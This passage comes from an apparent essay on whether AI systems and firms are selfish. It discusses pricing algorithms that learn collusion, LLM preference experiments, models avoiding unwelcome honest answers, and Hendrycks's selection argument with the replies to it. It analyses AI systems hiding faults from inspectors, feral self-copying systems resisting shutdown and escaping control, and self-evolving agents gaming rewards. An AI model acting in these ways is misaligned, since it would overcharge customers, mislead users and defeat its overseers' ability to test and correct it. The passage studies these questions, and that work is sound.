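Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. When the price had been 1.78, the other program typically cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next round. Both prices usually returned to their original levels within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices could not retaliate, and their prices stayed close to the competitive level. Calvano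 and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

### Were the programs really punishing each other?

de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off their learning and tested what they had learned. They also found that a forced one-round cut brought prices down and usually didn't pay. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other program cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a price cut. This looks less like punishment for undercutting than a reaction to any unfamiliar price.

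A strategy that enforces an agreed price could respond to every departure from it, including upward ones, so this evidence is not decisive. De Moraes and De Losso's calculation of the best plan against each partner is stronger evidence. A program that anticipated its partner's reactions over many rounds could have earned 17.5 per cent more on average than it did. Most of the programs had stopped experimenting without finding such a plan. The high prices therefore lasted because neither program tried a series of price cuts that would have been profitable.

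Calvano and colleagues had run a similar check and found that programs lost only about 0.2 per cent by not choosing the best response. De Moraes and De Losso think this check considered one change at a time, whereas a profitable plan may require several. They also retrained five pairs of programs until the strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the best plan still earned 10.4 per cent more. Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely, but the result makes it unlikely that shorter training explains the whole disagreement.

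Two further tests suggest that the programs had not learned a general strategy of cooperation and punishment. When de Moraes and De Losso matched programs with partners from other training runs, the markup over the competitive price fell by 80 per cent. They also matched each program with an opponent that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price for ever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it and so lost the high prices permanently.

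These criticisms concern the explanation for the high prices, which everyone agrees occurred. Another objection is that real firms could not reproduce the experiment. *Artificial Collusion* argues that competitors would have to commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same time and use the same settings, which would suggest an explicit agreement. The programs also learn slowly. In one typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds, which would take more than a year and a half if firms changed their prices every minute.

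*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that language models can work in many settings from ordinary written instructions, without learning each market from scratch, which makes them more plausible for real use. In Neves and Bussmann's simulations of a two-firm market, in *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. This happened in both English and Portuguese, though the language affected the results. In Lee's four-firm market, some models produced similar results and others did not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) warns that most such studies put nearly identical programs into very simple markets, while real firms use different models, instructions and information.

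Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because researchers can see the prices but usually not the programs. Besides the German petrol stations, Lee cites a study of Amazon that found price changes consistent with collusion, and another that found prices rose for all sellers when some adopted faster pricing technology. These findings are good evidence that pricing software can harm customers, but not that it has learned to punish competitors.

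### Is the firm or the program selfish?

In Calvano's market, two firms that both charge 1.78 each earn about 0.32 per round, compared with 0.22 if both charge the competitive price. At the higher price, the share of potential customers who buy nothing rises from about 6 to 17 per cent. If we treat the two firms together as the actor and their customers as the recipients, charging 1.78 is selfish by effect, with money as the currency and competitive pricing by both firms as the baseline.

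Neither firm can bring about that baseline alone. If only one firm cut its price to 1.47, it would earn 0.33 in that round, slightly more than before, and its rival's profit would halve to 0.16. Keeping the price at 1.78 for that round therefore costs the firm a little and greatly benefits its rival, so the choice is altruistic by effect when judged over one round and between the two firms.

Over many rounds, whether a firm is selfish to keep its price high depends on how its rival responds. If the rival punishes every price cut enough to make it unprofitable, the firm gains from its high price at its customers' expense. But if de Moraes and De Losso are right, the firm could usually have earned more by following a better plan than keeping its price high. Whether the programs punish each other also affects whether economists should call the pricing collusion.

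So far we have treated the firm as the actor, but we could instead treat each program as the actor and measure its gains by its score. Since the score is the firm's profit, the program gains whenever the firm does. But suppose a charity buys the firm and spends the profits on a hospital. The program would set the same prices and get the same score, while the money would now benefit patients. The score measures how well the program does its task, but not who is better off.

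The firm is a better candidate for selfishness because it receives the money and can choose a different objective. Its managers might not have expected the program to raise prices, but if they notice that customers are paying more and leave it running, they are choosing between profit and their customers' interests. The program cannot make that choice because its record contains only prices and the firm's profits.

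### Does maximising a score amount to preferring?

Economists often infer preferences from choices. If a shopper regularly takes apples when pears are available at the same price, an economist can say that the shopper prefers apples without asking what she thinks or feels. In the behaviourist form of revealed preference theory, a preference is nothing more than such a pattern of choice.

Mentalists hold that preferences are real mental states that help explain choices. Dietrich and List (2016) defend this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and compare preferences to electrons, which scientists accept as real although they cannot observe them directly.

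The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a leading critic of revealed preference theory, argues that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Someone who picks up a glass of salt water, thinking it is fresh, does not prefer salt water. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists need to take account of the chooser's mind only when describing the options. The option here is "a glass she takes to contain fresh water", and economists can still treat the preference itself as a pattern in her choices.

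The pricing programs present a similar problem. Most of them passed up plans that would have earned more. It is more natural to say that they sought profit but wrongly estimated where a price cut would lead, although an observer who looked only at their prices and profits might conclude that they did not prefer profit. The estimates play the part of beliefs, and each program always takes the option with the highest estimated profit.

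A behaviourist who accepts Thoma's concession could therefore say that the program prefers more profit. Mentalists who count functional states as preferences would agree, because the program's estimates are real and determine the price it sets, but those who require feeling would not.

Even if the program prefers profit, that is not a selfish motive. A selfish person gives other people too little weight. We can criticise even selfish people who never think about others, because they could. Nothing in a Q-learning program's table of prices and estimates stands for a customer, so the program could not have given customers more weight. Language models are different, because they can describe in detail how a high price affects a poor family.

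### Consistent choices in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and repeated the questions with the order reversed.

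They then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, for example, and each has a variance of 0.18, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

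The utilities matched the preferences of larger models more closely. Inconsistent preferences can form a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

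"Utility Engineering" compared how much language models valued the well-being of different individuals, measured in years of healthy life. The paper said that "GPT-4o is selfish" because OpenAI's model valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The choices were hypothetical and nobody gained or lost anything, so "selfish" can't refer to their effects. If it refers to the model's motive, the claim needs more support, because most people would probably rank their own well-being above a stranger's, and we don't call them selfish for that alone.

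Consistent choices don't establish a motive. A kitchen scale ranks parcels by weight consistently, but it doesn't prefer heavy ones. A language model's answers might likewise be consistent because they draw on a stable picture of what an AI character would say. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence against this. In response to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, though this shows only that one set of answers predicts another.

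Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings affect how well a model works. They first confirmed that seven models chose consistently. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and other texts for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. If the rankings motivated the models, the models should have written better texts for the outcomes they had ranked high.

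The models did not write better when a higher-ranked outcome was at stake. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were urged to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were able to write better. They also wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful.

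This is good evidence that a consistent ranking need not act as an incentive. It doesn't directly test the claim about GPT-4o's selfishness, because the prizes were lives saved in different groups and changes in policy, none of which would benefit the model. A more direct test would be to offer a model a prize that benefits it, such as longer operation, and see whether it worked harder.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether a model has a single ranking of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treated inconsistent choices as random noise around one set of utilities. The newer paper found that the inconsistencies had a structure that persisted when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. A diner might rank some restaurants by price and others by their food. If models do something like this, a single figure for how much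 a model values itself may depend on which comparisons the researchers used to calculate it.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed greatly. They noted that this does not mean current models actively resist such changes. The finding also does not show that a model values its own continuation as an end. A model that ranked saving lives highly might rank a change in its preferences low because the changed model would save fewer lives, much as the delivery robot might stay on only to deliver parcels.

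### When models have to do what they choose

A model doesn't have to act on a hypothetical choice, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models chose the smaller number more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

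In another experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if that answer might have helped the person asking. Wang and colleagues treat these preferences as stable dispositions to choose and leave open whether the models feel anything.

A human adviser who avoided awkward questions to have an easier day could be selfish, because clients would go without advice they needed. The models' choices could harm users in the same way. But to call the models selfish by effect, we would have to say what they gained. We could count getting a preferred task as a gain, but then any system that chooses consistently would gain from its choices by definition. Evidence that the choice improved something else, such as the model's later performance, would make the claim more informative.

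### Reasoning models in cooperation games

Gains and losses are easier to measure in economic games, because players win and lose points. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

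In the public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep or contribute them. All contributions are doubled and divided equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets 50 back, and each of the others also gets 50. In the dictator game, a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

| | Times it contributed, out of 100 | Average points given to partner |
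|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 96 | 50 |
| **o1 (reasoning)** | 20 | 42 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 100 | 47 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning)** | 2 | 30 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 23 | 49 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 0 | 28 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 99 | 41 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning)** | 93 | 32 |

The reasoning models gave less in every family. Differences in training might explain some of this, but when Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out five or six steps of reasoning before it chose, its contributions fell by about 60 per cent. They suggest that reasoning methods may carry over a competitive outlook from programs designed to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This is speculative, and Claude made 93 contributions, so reasoning may not always have such a large effect.

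Keeping the points is selfish by effect. Compared with contributing them, it leaves the model 50 points better off and each of the other three players 50 points worse off. But the model can't buy anything with the points, so this describes only its success in the game.

The motive is harder to establish. The instructions explained how players earned points but did not tell the models to earn as many as possible. A reasoning model may still have treated the game as an exam question and worked out the standard game theory answer, which is to keep the points. Giving that answer in an exam doesn't make a student selfish. One of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning did include a step about ensuring self-interest, but a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what produced its choice.

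The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google were also less likely to spend points on punishing others. In one game, a player had taken 30 points from another, and the model could spend 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so 98 times out of 100, and o1 did so 59 times. Declining to punish saves the model points but also spares the taker, so whether it looks selfish or lenient depends on whom we count as the recipient.

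Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and shared in GPT-4o's contributions. But all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. As in Wilson's example of the two groups, the less generous type did better than the more generous type within a mixed group, but groups made up only of the less generous type did worse. GPT-4o also contributed less as the rounds went on if o1 was in its group, and groups with more o1 models earned less overall.

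## Will competition among AI systems make them selfish?

The models gained nothing from the points in Li and Shirado's games. Outside such games, AI systems do compete for something, because companies keep and copy the systems that serve them well and drop the rest. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this competition is a form of natural selection and will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish.

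### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the premise that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The systems vary because banks, armies and hospitals want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers adapt existing models, reuse training methods that worked and imitate their rivals. Some systems spread more than others because more people adopt them.

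His next premise is that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs alike would spread less than one that made them kill other males' cubs. Hendrycks expects something similar when one company tells its AI system never to break the law and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has all the options the first has, and some others. If it earns slightly more, other companies will copy it. Likewise, if two systems work equally well, the one that is harder to switch off is more likely to be running a year later.

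Even a small advantage can be enough to make the looser instruction common. Suppose one system in 100 has it, and in each round of copying these systems multiply 10 per cent faster than the others. After 50 rounds they make up just over half of the total. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations is what matters, and AI generations could be very short.

Selection can also favour helping, so he has to explain why it would not make AI systems help people. AI systems are not our relatives, so *r*, the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule, is zero, and no benefit to us could outweigh a cost to them. Exchanging favours with people benefits AI systems only while people have something to offer, and he thinks we will not once AI systems are far more capable than we are. Group selection would favour helping people only if groups that include people outperformed groups made up only of AI systems.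 And a system could work out what is morally right without acting on it.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will tend to be selfish, even if careful developers build some that are not. The step about favours is the least secure. People still own the chips and pay for the electricity, so a system that serves them has a large advantage over one that doesn't. His argument works only if that advantage disappears, and whether it does depends on who controls those resources as well as on how capable the systems become.

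### An AI system that takes somebody's job

Hendrycks writes that calling an AI selfish "does not refer to conscious selfish intent, but rather selfish behavior". His example is a system that automates a task and puts a person out of a job. He says this is often selfish behaviour without intent, and that the system may not know what a human is.

Suppose a translation agency pays a translator £30,000 a year, then replaces her with a program that costs £3,000. The agency saves £27,000, the program's developer receives £3,000, and the translator loses £30,000 a year until she finds other work. If we count money and compare the result with keeping her on, the agency is selfish by effect, but the program, which receives no money, is not.

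The program does gain if we count copies, since the agency has installed one more. Counting copies is closer to Hendrycks's own measure, which is the spread of information rather than well-being. But the translator's genes are as common as before, unless her lower income leads her to have fewer children. The loser by this measure is a rival program that the agency would otherwise have installed. If the agency would have replaced the translator with that rival anyway, choosing this program did not make her worse off.

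Hendrycks could instead measure gains and losses by share of the work. He treats automation as a sign that selection is favouring AI systems over humans, and by this measure the program gains what the translator loses. By the same measure, however, the power loom was selfish towards weavers who worked by hand. He might accept that, since he also calls addictive technologies selfish, but then the example gives us no special reason to worry about AI. The reason has to come from his prediction elsewhere that AI systems will act to protect their position, whereas a loom could not persuade a mill owner to keep it.

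It was also the agency that decided to replace her. Hendrycks's example of an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers is better because the system itself makes the decision, although the savings still go to the firm. He acknowledges that in many of his examples the AI system is not the only cause of the harm.

### Blind selection and breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but think them too weak to support the conclusion. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's view that a process can be Darwinian to different degrees. The degree depends on factors such as how faithfully things are copied, whether small changes make small differences to success, and whether success depends on a thing's own features or on luck. Beeches are a clear case, because seedlings differ slightly from their parents in ways that affect which survive. Most computer viruses are a marginal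 case, because they multiply without varying.

AI development differs from the clear cases. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a system's features do not all come from its predecessors. Developers can replace a whole design at once instead of changing it gradually. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which systems to keep.

Borrowing between lineages may matter less than Boudry and Friederich suggest. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking a gene from an unrelated lineage, which speeds up their evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a proposal that AI systems could similarly find and add code that helps them survive. Their lines of descent would then mix, but selection could still act on the pieces of code.

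Their main objection is that Hendrycks switches between two senses of selection. Lewontin's conditions hold whether or not a breeder chooses which animals have young. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks uses this broad sense to show that AI systems undergo selection, then predicts selfishness from what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses. The mistake resembles arguing that chess strengthens the heart because chess is exercise for the mind and exercise strengthens the heart.

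Breeding can have the opposite result from blind selection, as it did when people bred dogs to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates, while AI systems are fully domesticated so far. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models.

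A domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select the AI weapons that kill most effectively. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the selectors want.

They apply the same reasoning to talk of selfish replicators, which they think explains little when an intelligent being does the selecting. Saying that a chatbot tricks people into copying it by being helpful is like saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders. The claim about the chatbot adds nothing, because we already know that people want help.

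### Pressures that nobody chose

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here because competition limits what people can choose. A developer might prefer to sell a system that it understands well, but release a more powerful and less predictable one because its rivals will. In 1997 the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to systems that learn for themselves because they perform better, even though they are much harder to understand.

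Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason this would favour an instinct for self-preservation.

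The comparison with airlines works best when the buyers are the people harmed. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to avoid careless airlines. A firm that buys a pricing program has no such reason to avoid one that overcharges the firm's customers. Competition for buyers can therefore make AI systems safer for their buyers while leaving other people worse off, in which case regulation has to protect those other people.

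In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question. Their paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They objected that Boudry and Friederich had assumed central control. When developers publish a model for anyone to copy and modify, many people select among the versions. A social media platform may favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers, even if the developer wanted a docile model.

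In May 2026 Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers, for example, created crop varieties without any central plan. He thinks selectors who want different things make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, just as dog breeds have developed in many directions. If a platform chooses a model because it is addictive, the harm comes from the platform's pursuit of profit, as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette.

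That is a reasonable account of who is to blame, but it is compatible with much of Hendrycks's prediction. Dog breeders disagree about what makes a good dog, whereas most platforms want more of their users' time, so the platforms' separate choices could push AI systems in the same direction. Systems that keep teenagers awake could spread even if no platform wants teenagers to lose sleep.

### What breeders cannot see

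Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Hendrycks points out that when people reward an AI system for telling the truth, they actually reward it for saying what they believe to be true. Similarly, developers who want an obedient system can only reward systems that appear obedient when tested.

A system might hide its selfishness until the tests are over. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. They add that for a Darwinian explanation to work, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without prompting the designers to select against it.

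They are right about a system that plans to deceive, but selection can favour a misleading appearance without any plan. A moth whose markings fool birds has no idea that it is fooling them. Return to the systems that multiply 10 per cent faster because they sometimes break the law. If inspectors find and remove 12 per cent of them in each round, their numbers relative to the other systems change by a factor of

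1.1 × 0.88 = 0.97

and they gradually disappear. Now suppose that a few of them break the law in ways that are harder to notice, so that inspectors remove only 5 per cent. The factor for these systems is

1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045

and they spread. The inspectors have eliminated the offences they could see and left the others to multiply, although none of the systems needs to know that anybody is inspecting it.

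This example assumes that the inspectors don't improve. Boudry points out that AI companies retrain their models when they find deception, and that models have scored better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. But we would expect better scores whether the models had really improved or selection had favoured models whose faults the tests miss, so the scores alone are not enough to show that the models have improved.

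Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (July 2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can evaluate a complicated AI system only by its outward behaviour, in which a dangerous fault may seldom show. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. If a million people each used the system once a day, about ten disasters would occur daily.

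Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs by appearance and behaviour while knowing nothing about genes. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the April paper from Szathmáry's institute, suggests an important difference. Farmers have mostly selected for traits that did not make animals harder to control, such as milk yield, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape control.

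Boudry objects that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a poor comparison, though, because being good at chess doesn't help a program do anything else. A system that can write software and persuade people has more ways to get round a restriction. Even so, being able to escape does not give a system a reason to try, which is Boudry's main point.

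He also argues that AI systems have nothing to gain by deceiving anyone. Genes have interests in a thin sense, because their effects determine how common they become, but he says the future spread of a released language model does not depend on whether it deceives people successfully. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that companies select against deception by retraining their models. If a type of model becomes less common when companies detect its deception, then types whose deception goes undetected have an advantage over those that are caught. The copy a customer is using may gain nothing by deceiving, but an individual moth's markings also matter to evolution only through its descendants.

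### Systems that reproduce without human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of how AI systems reproduce. They call AI systems that copy themselves without supervision "feral", the word used for animals that escape and breed on their own. If such systems varied and competed for computing power over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect selection to favour those that resisted being switched off.

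Simulations give some support to the idea that competition can make AI systems selfish. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved among them, although nobody had intended this.

It is less clear how close current AI development is to such a world. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, and successful versions become the parents of new ones. Müller and colleagues thought methods like this were moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes the system as breeding, because its success depends on coding tests that people chose. Agents that also set their own rewards would not meet his criterion for breeding. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) warns that these agents may find loopholes in the rewards they have defined, and people would then no longer be deciding what counts as success.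 Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system's ability to evolve requires controls.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, though they note that evolution did not produce this ability.

A feral system would start with the traits its breeders had given it. One reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. But *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) warns that traits which selection does not maintain drift away over generations. Obedience would therefore last only if it helped the systems spread, or if few generations had passed.

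Attempts to remove feral systems could make the problem worse, since the survivors would be those best at evading removal, just as the bacteria that survive antibiotics are the most resistant ones. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that people would have obedient AI systems to help them.

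A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but an AI system that could obtain its own electricity and chips would not need people to survive. Such a system may be more like a competitor than a parasite, and competitors sometimes eliminate one another. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies. His case therefore depends on the obedient systems staying obedient and at least as capable as the feral ones.

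Even then, selection might not stay blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent systems would plan their own development. Their development would then depend on the goals they already had, and we could no longer use Hendrycks's argument from natural selection to predict it.

### Does the conclusion need selfish motives?

Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour but doesn't always keep to that definition. He concludes that influential AI systems will be selfish, and explains that they "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". This is a claim about motives, and it doesn't follow from the claim about behaviour. The program that replaced the translator might be strongly disposed to do whatever the agency asked. Dawkins made a similar mistake when he moved from selfish genes to people who are born selfish.

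Much of Hendrycks's warning requires only that AI systems have selfish effects. The rabies virus alters the behaviour of the mammals it infects without having motives or intelligence. AI systems could likewise harm people by using resources people need, or by spreading because they are addictive, whether or not anything in them represents their own survival.

Other parts of the warning require AI systems to have goals and some representation of what people are likely to do, because Hendrycks predicts that selfish systems will anticipate our attempts to contain them and plan ways around them. These could be functional states without any feeling, so his argument does not require AI systems to be conscious. The goals also need not be selfish, just as the delivery robot's goal was not.

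Boudry and Friederich define selfishness more narrowly. They would call an AI system that understood its own situation selfish if its continued existence were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. *Instrumental succession* argues that people expect AI systems to resemble evolved organisms in this way because they overlook how differently the two came about. Boudry and Friederich may be right that companies have little reason to breed systems that value their own survival for its own sake. Competition may still favour systems that spread at other people's expense, as Hendrycks claims, because a company can profit from an addictive program that would do nothing to save itself.

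## Does competition make firms act selfishly whatever their managers want?

Suppose the managers of the firm with the tank of chemical waste would rather pay a contractor to treat the waste. If rival firms empty their tanks into the river and charge lower prices, the managers may have to do the same or close the firm. Economists have long used a more general version of this argument. Firms that keep losing money eventually disappear, so an economist who knows what a firm must do to survive may be able to predict how firms behave without knowing what anybody in them wants.

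### Surviving without maximising

The economist Armen Alchian doubted that anyone can follow the instruction "maximise profit". Suppose a shopkeeper can stock one product that will certainly earn £100, or another that is equally likely to earn £220 or nothing. The second earns more on average but is riskier. The shopkeeper may prefer one of them, but nobody can say in advance which will earn more.

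Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) looks at firms' results instead of their aims. Only firms that make profits survive, whether the profits came from planning or luck. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. An economist who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the travellers.

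Even long success can be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, if players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen. Someone who saw only those dozen pairs might mistake the leaders' luck for skill.

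Selection can also make an industry respond to a change when none of its firms do. Suppose one firm employs ten people and spends £200 a day on machinery, while another produces the same output with six people and £600 of machinery. At a daily wage of £80, the first firm's costs are £1,000 and the second's are £1,080. If the wage rises to £120, their costs become £1,400 and £1,320, so the second firm now has the lower costs. If firms like the first close, the industry will employ fewer people for each machine, even if every manager truthfully tells a researcher that the new wage changed nothing in their firm.

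Alchian argued that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, and that it gets them by doing better than its actual competitors. Similarly, the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. This is a weaker claim than the one economists often credit him with, that surviving firms behave like profit maximisers. He warned that economists might be assuming too much if they expected firms to end up doing what perfect foresight would have recommended.

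Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable course. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which he suggested lie as if each had worked out how to get the most sunlight, although leaves calculate nothing. In his view, a firm may act from habit or by chance, but it will prosper if its choices happen to maximise profit, and otherwise it will tend to lose resources. Friedman thought this "natural selection" helped to justify treating firms as profit maximisers.

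According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation now claim Alchian's paper as support. The evolutionary economists have the better case. Suppose one bakery makes £20,000 a year, a second makes £5,000 and a third loses £10,000, while the best-run bakery possible would make £50,000. The third closes, but the other two can stay open indefinitely while making far less than that. They will have to improve only if a better bakery opens and takes their customers.

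### Markets full of random traders

Other economists asked how orderly a market would be if the people in it had no strategy. In 1962 Gary Becker considered shoppers who spend their whole budget but divide it between two goods at random. Suppose each shopper has £12, apples cost £1 and loaves cost £2. On average, each shopper spends £6 on each good and so buys six apples and three loaves. If the price of a loaf rises to £3, the average falls to two loaves. Demand for bread falls when its price rises, as in standard economic theory, even though no shopper has compared the options.

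In Peck's (2006) general formula, shoppers who spend an average share *α* of their income *I* on a good with price *p* buy an average of *αI*/*p* of it. A shopper with a standard kind of preferences who maximised satisfaction would buy the same amount. An economist therefore can't tell from the average whether shoppers are maximising satisfaction.

According to Langlois (2009) in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because Becker's model still assumes that consumers take prices as given. The model does not explain how those prices arise.

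Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, let random traders set the prices too. They used a double auction with six buyers and six sellers, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each seller had a cost for every unit, and each buyer had a value for every unit, which was the amount the experimenters would pay the buyer for it. Traders didn't know each other's costs or values.

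Some of the markets had business students as traders. In others, the traders were computer programs that submitted random prices of up to 200, with no learning or memory. "Unconstrained" programs could submit any price in that range, even one that would lose them money. "Constrained" programs could not bid more than a unit's value or ask for less than its cost.

Gode and Sunder compared the markets by allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total gain that any set of trades could have produced. If a seller with a cost of 40 sells to a buyer who values the good at 120, for example, their combined gain is 80, whatever the price. Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different costs and values, and *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the results.

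| Efficiency (%) | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconstrained programs** | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| **Constrained programs** | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| **Students** | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained programs did about as well as the students in four markets and better in the fifth. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and Gode were so surprised they spent months looking for errors in their software. They found many, but none that changed the result.

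The auction's rules explain much of why the goods tend to go to the buyers who value them most, although no buyer is trying to get a bargain. Suppose the lowest asking price is 90. A constrained buyer who values the unit at 150 picks a random bid between 0 and 150, which reaches 90 two times in five. A buyer who values it at 60 cannot bid above 60, so never reaches 90.

### Who stops the traders from losing money?

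Gode and Sunder called the rule that kept their constrained programs from trading at a loss a form of market discipline, and concluded that efficiency doesn't require profit motivation. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market imposes such a rule. An auctioneer may stop a buyer with £100 from bidding £110. But if she values the wheat at only £60, he has no reason to stop her from bidding £80, and doesn't know what she thinks it is worth. To enforce the rule, he would have to interrogate her and confiscate the £40 she has above that value. The refusal to trade at a loss therefore comes from the trader and is a simple form of rationality.

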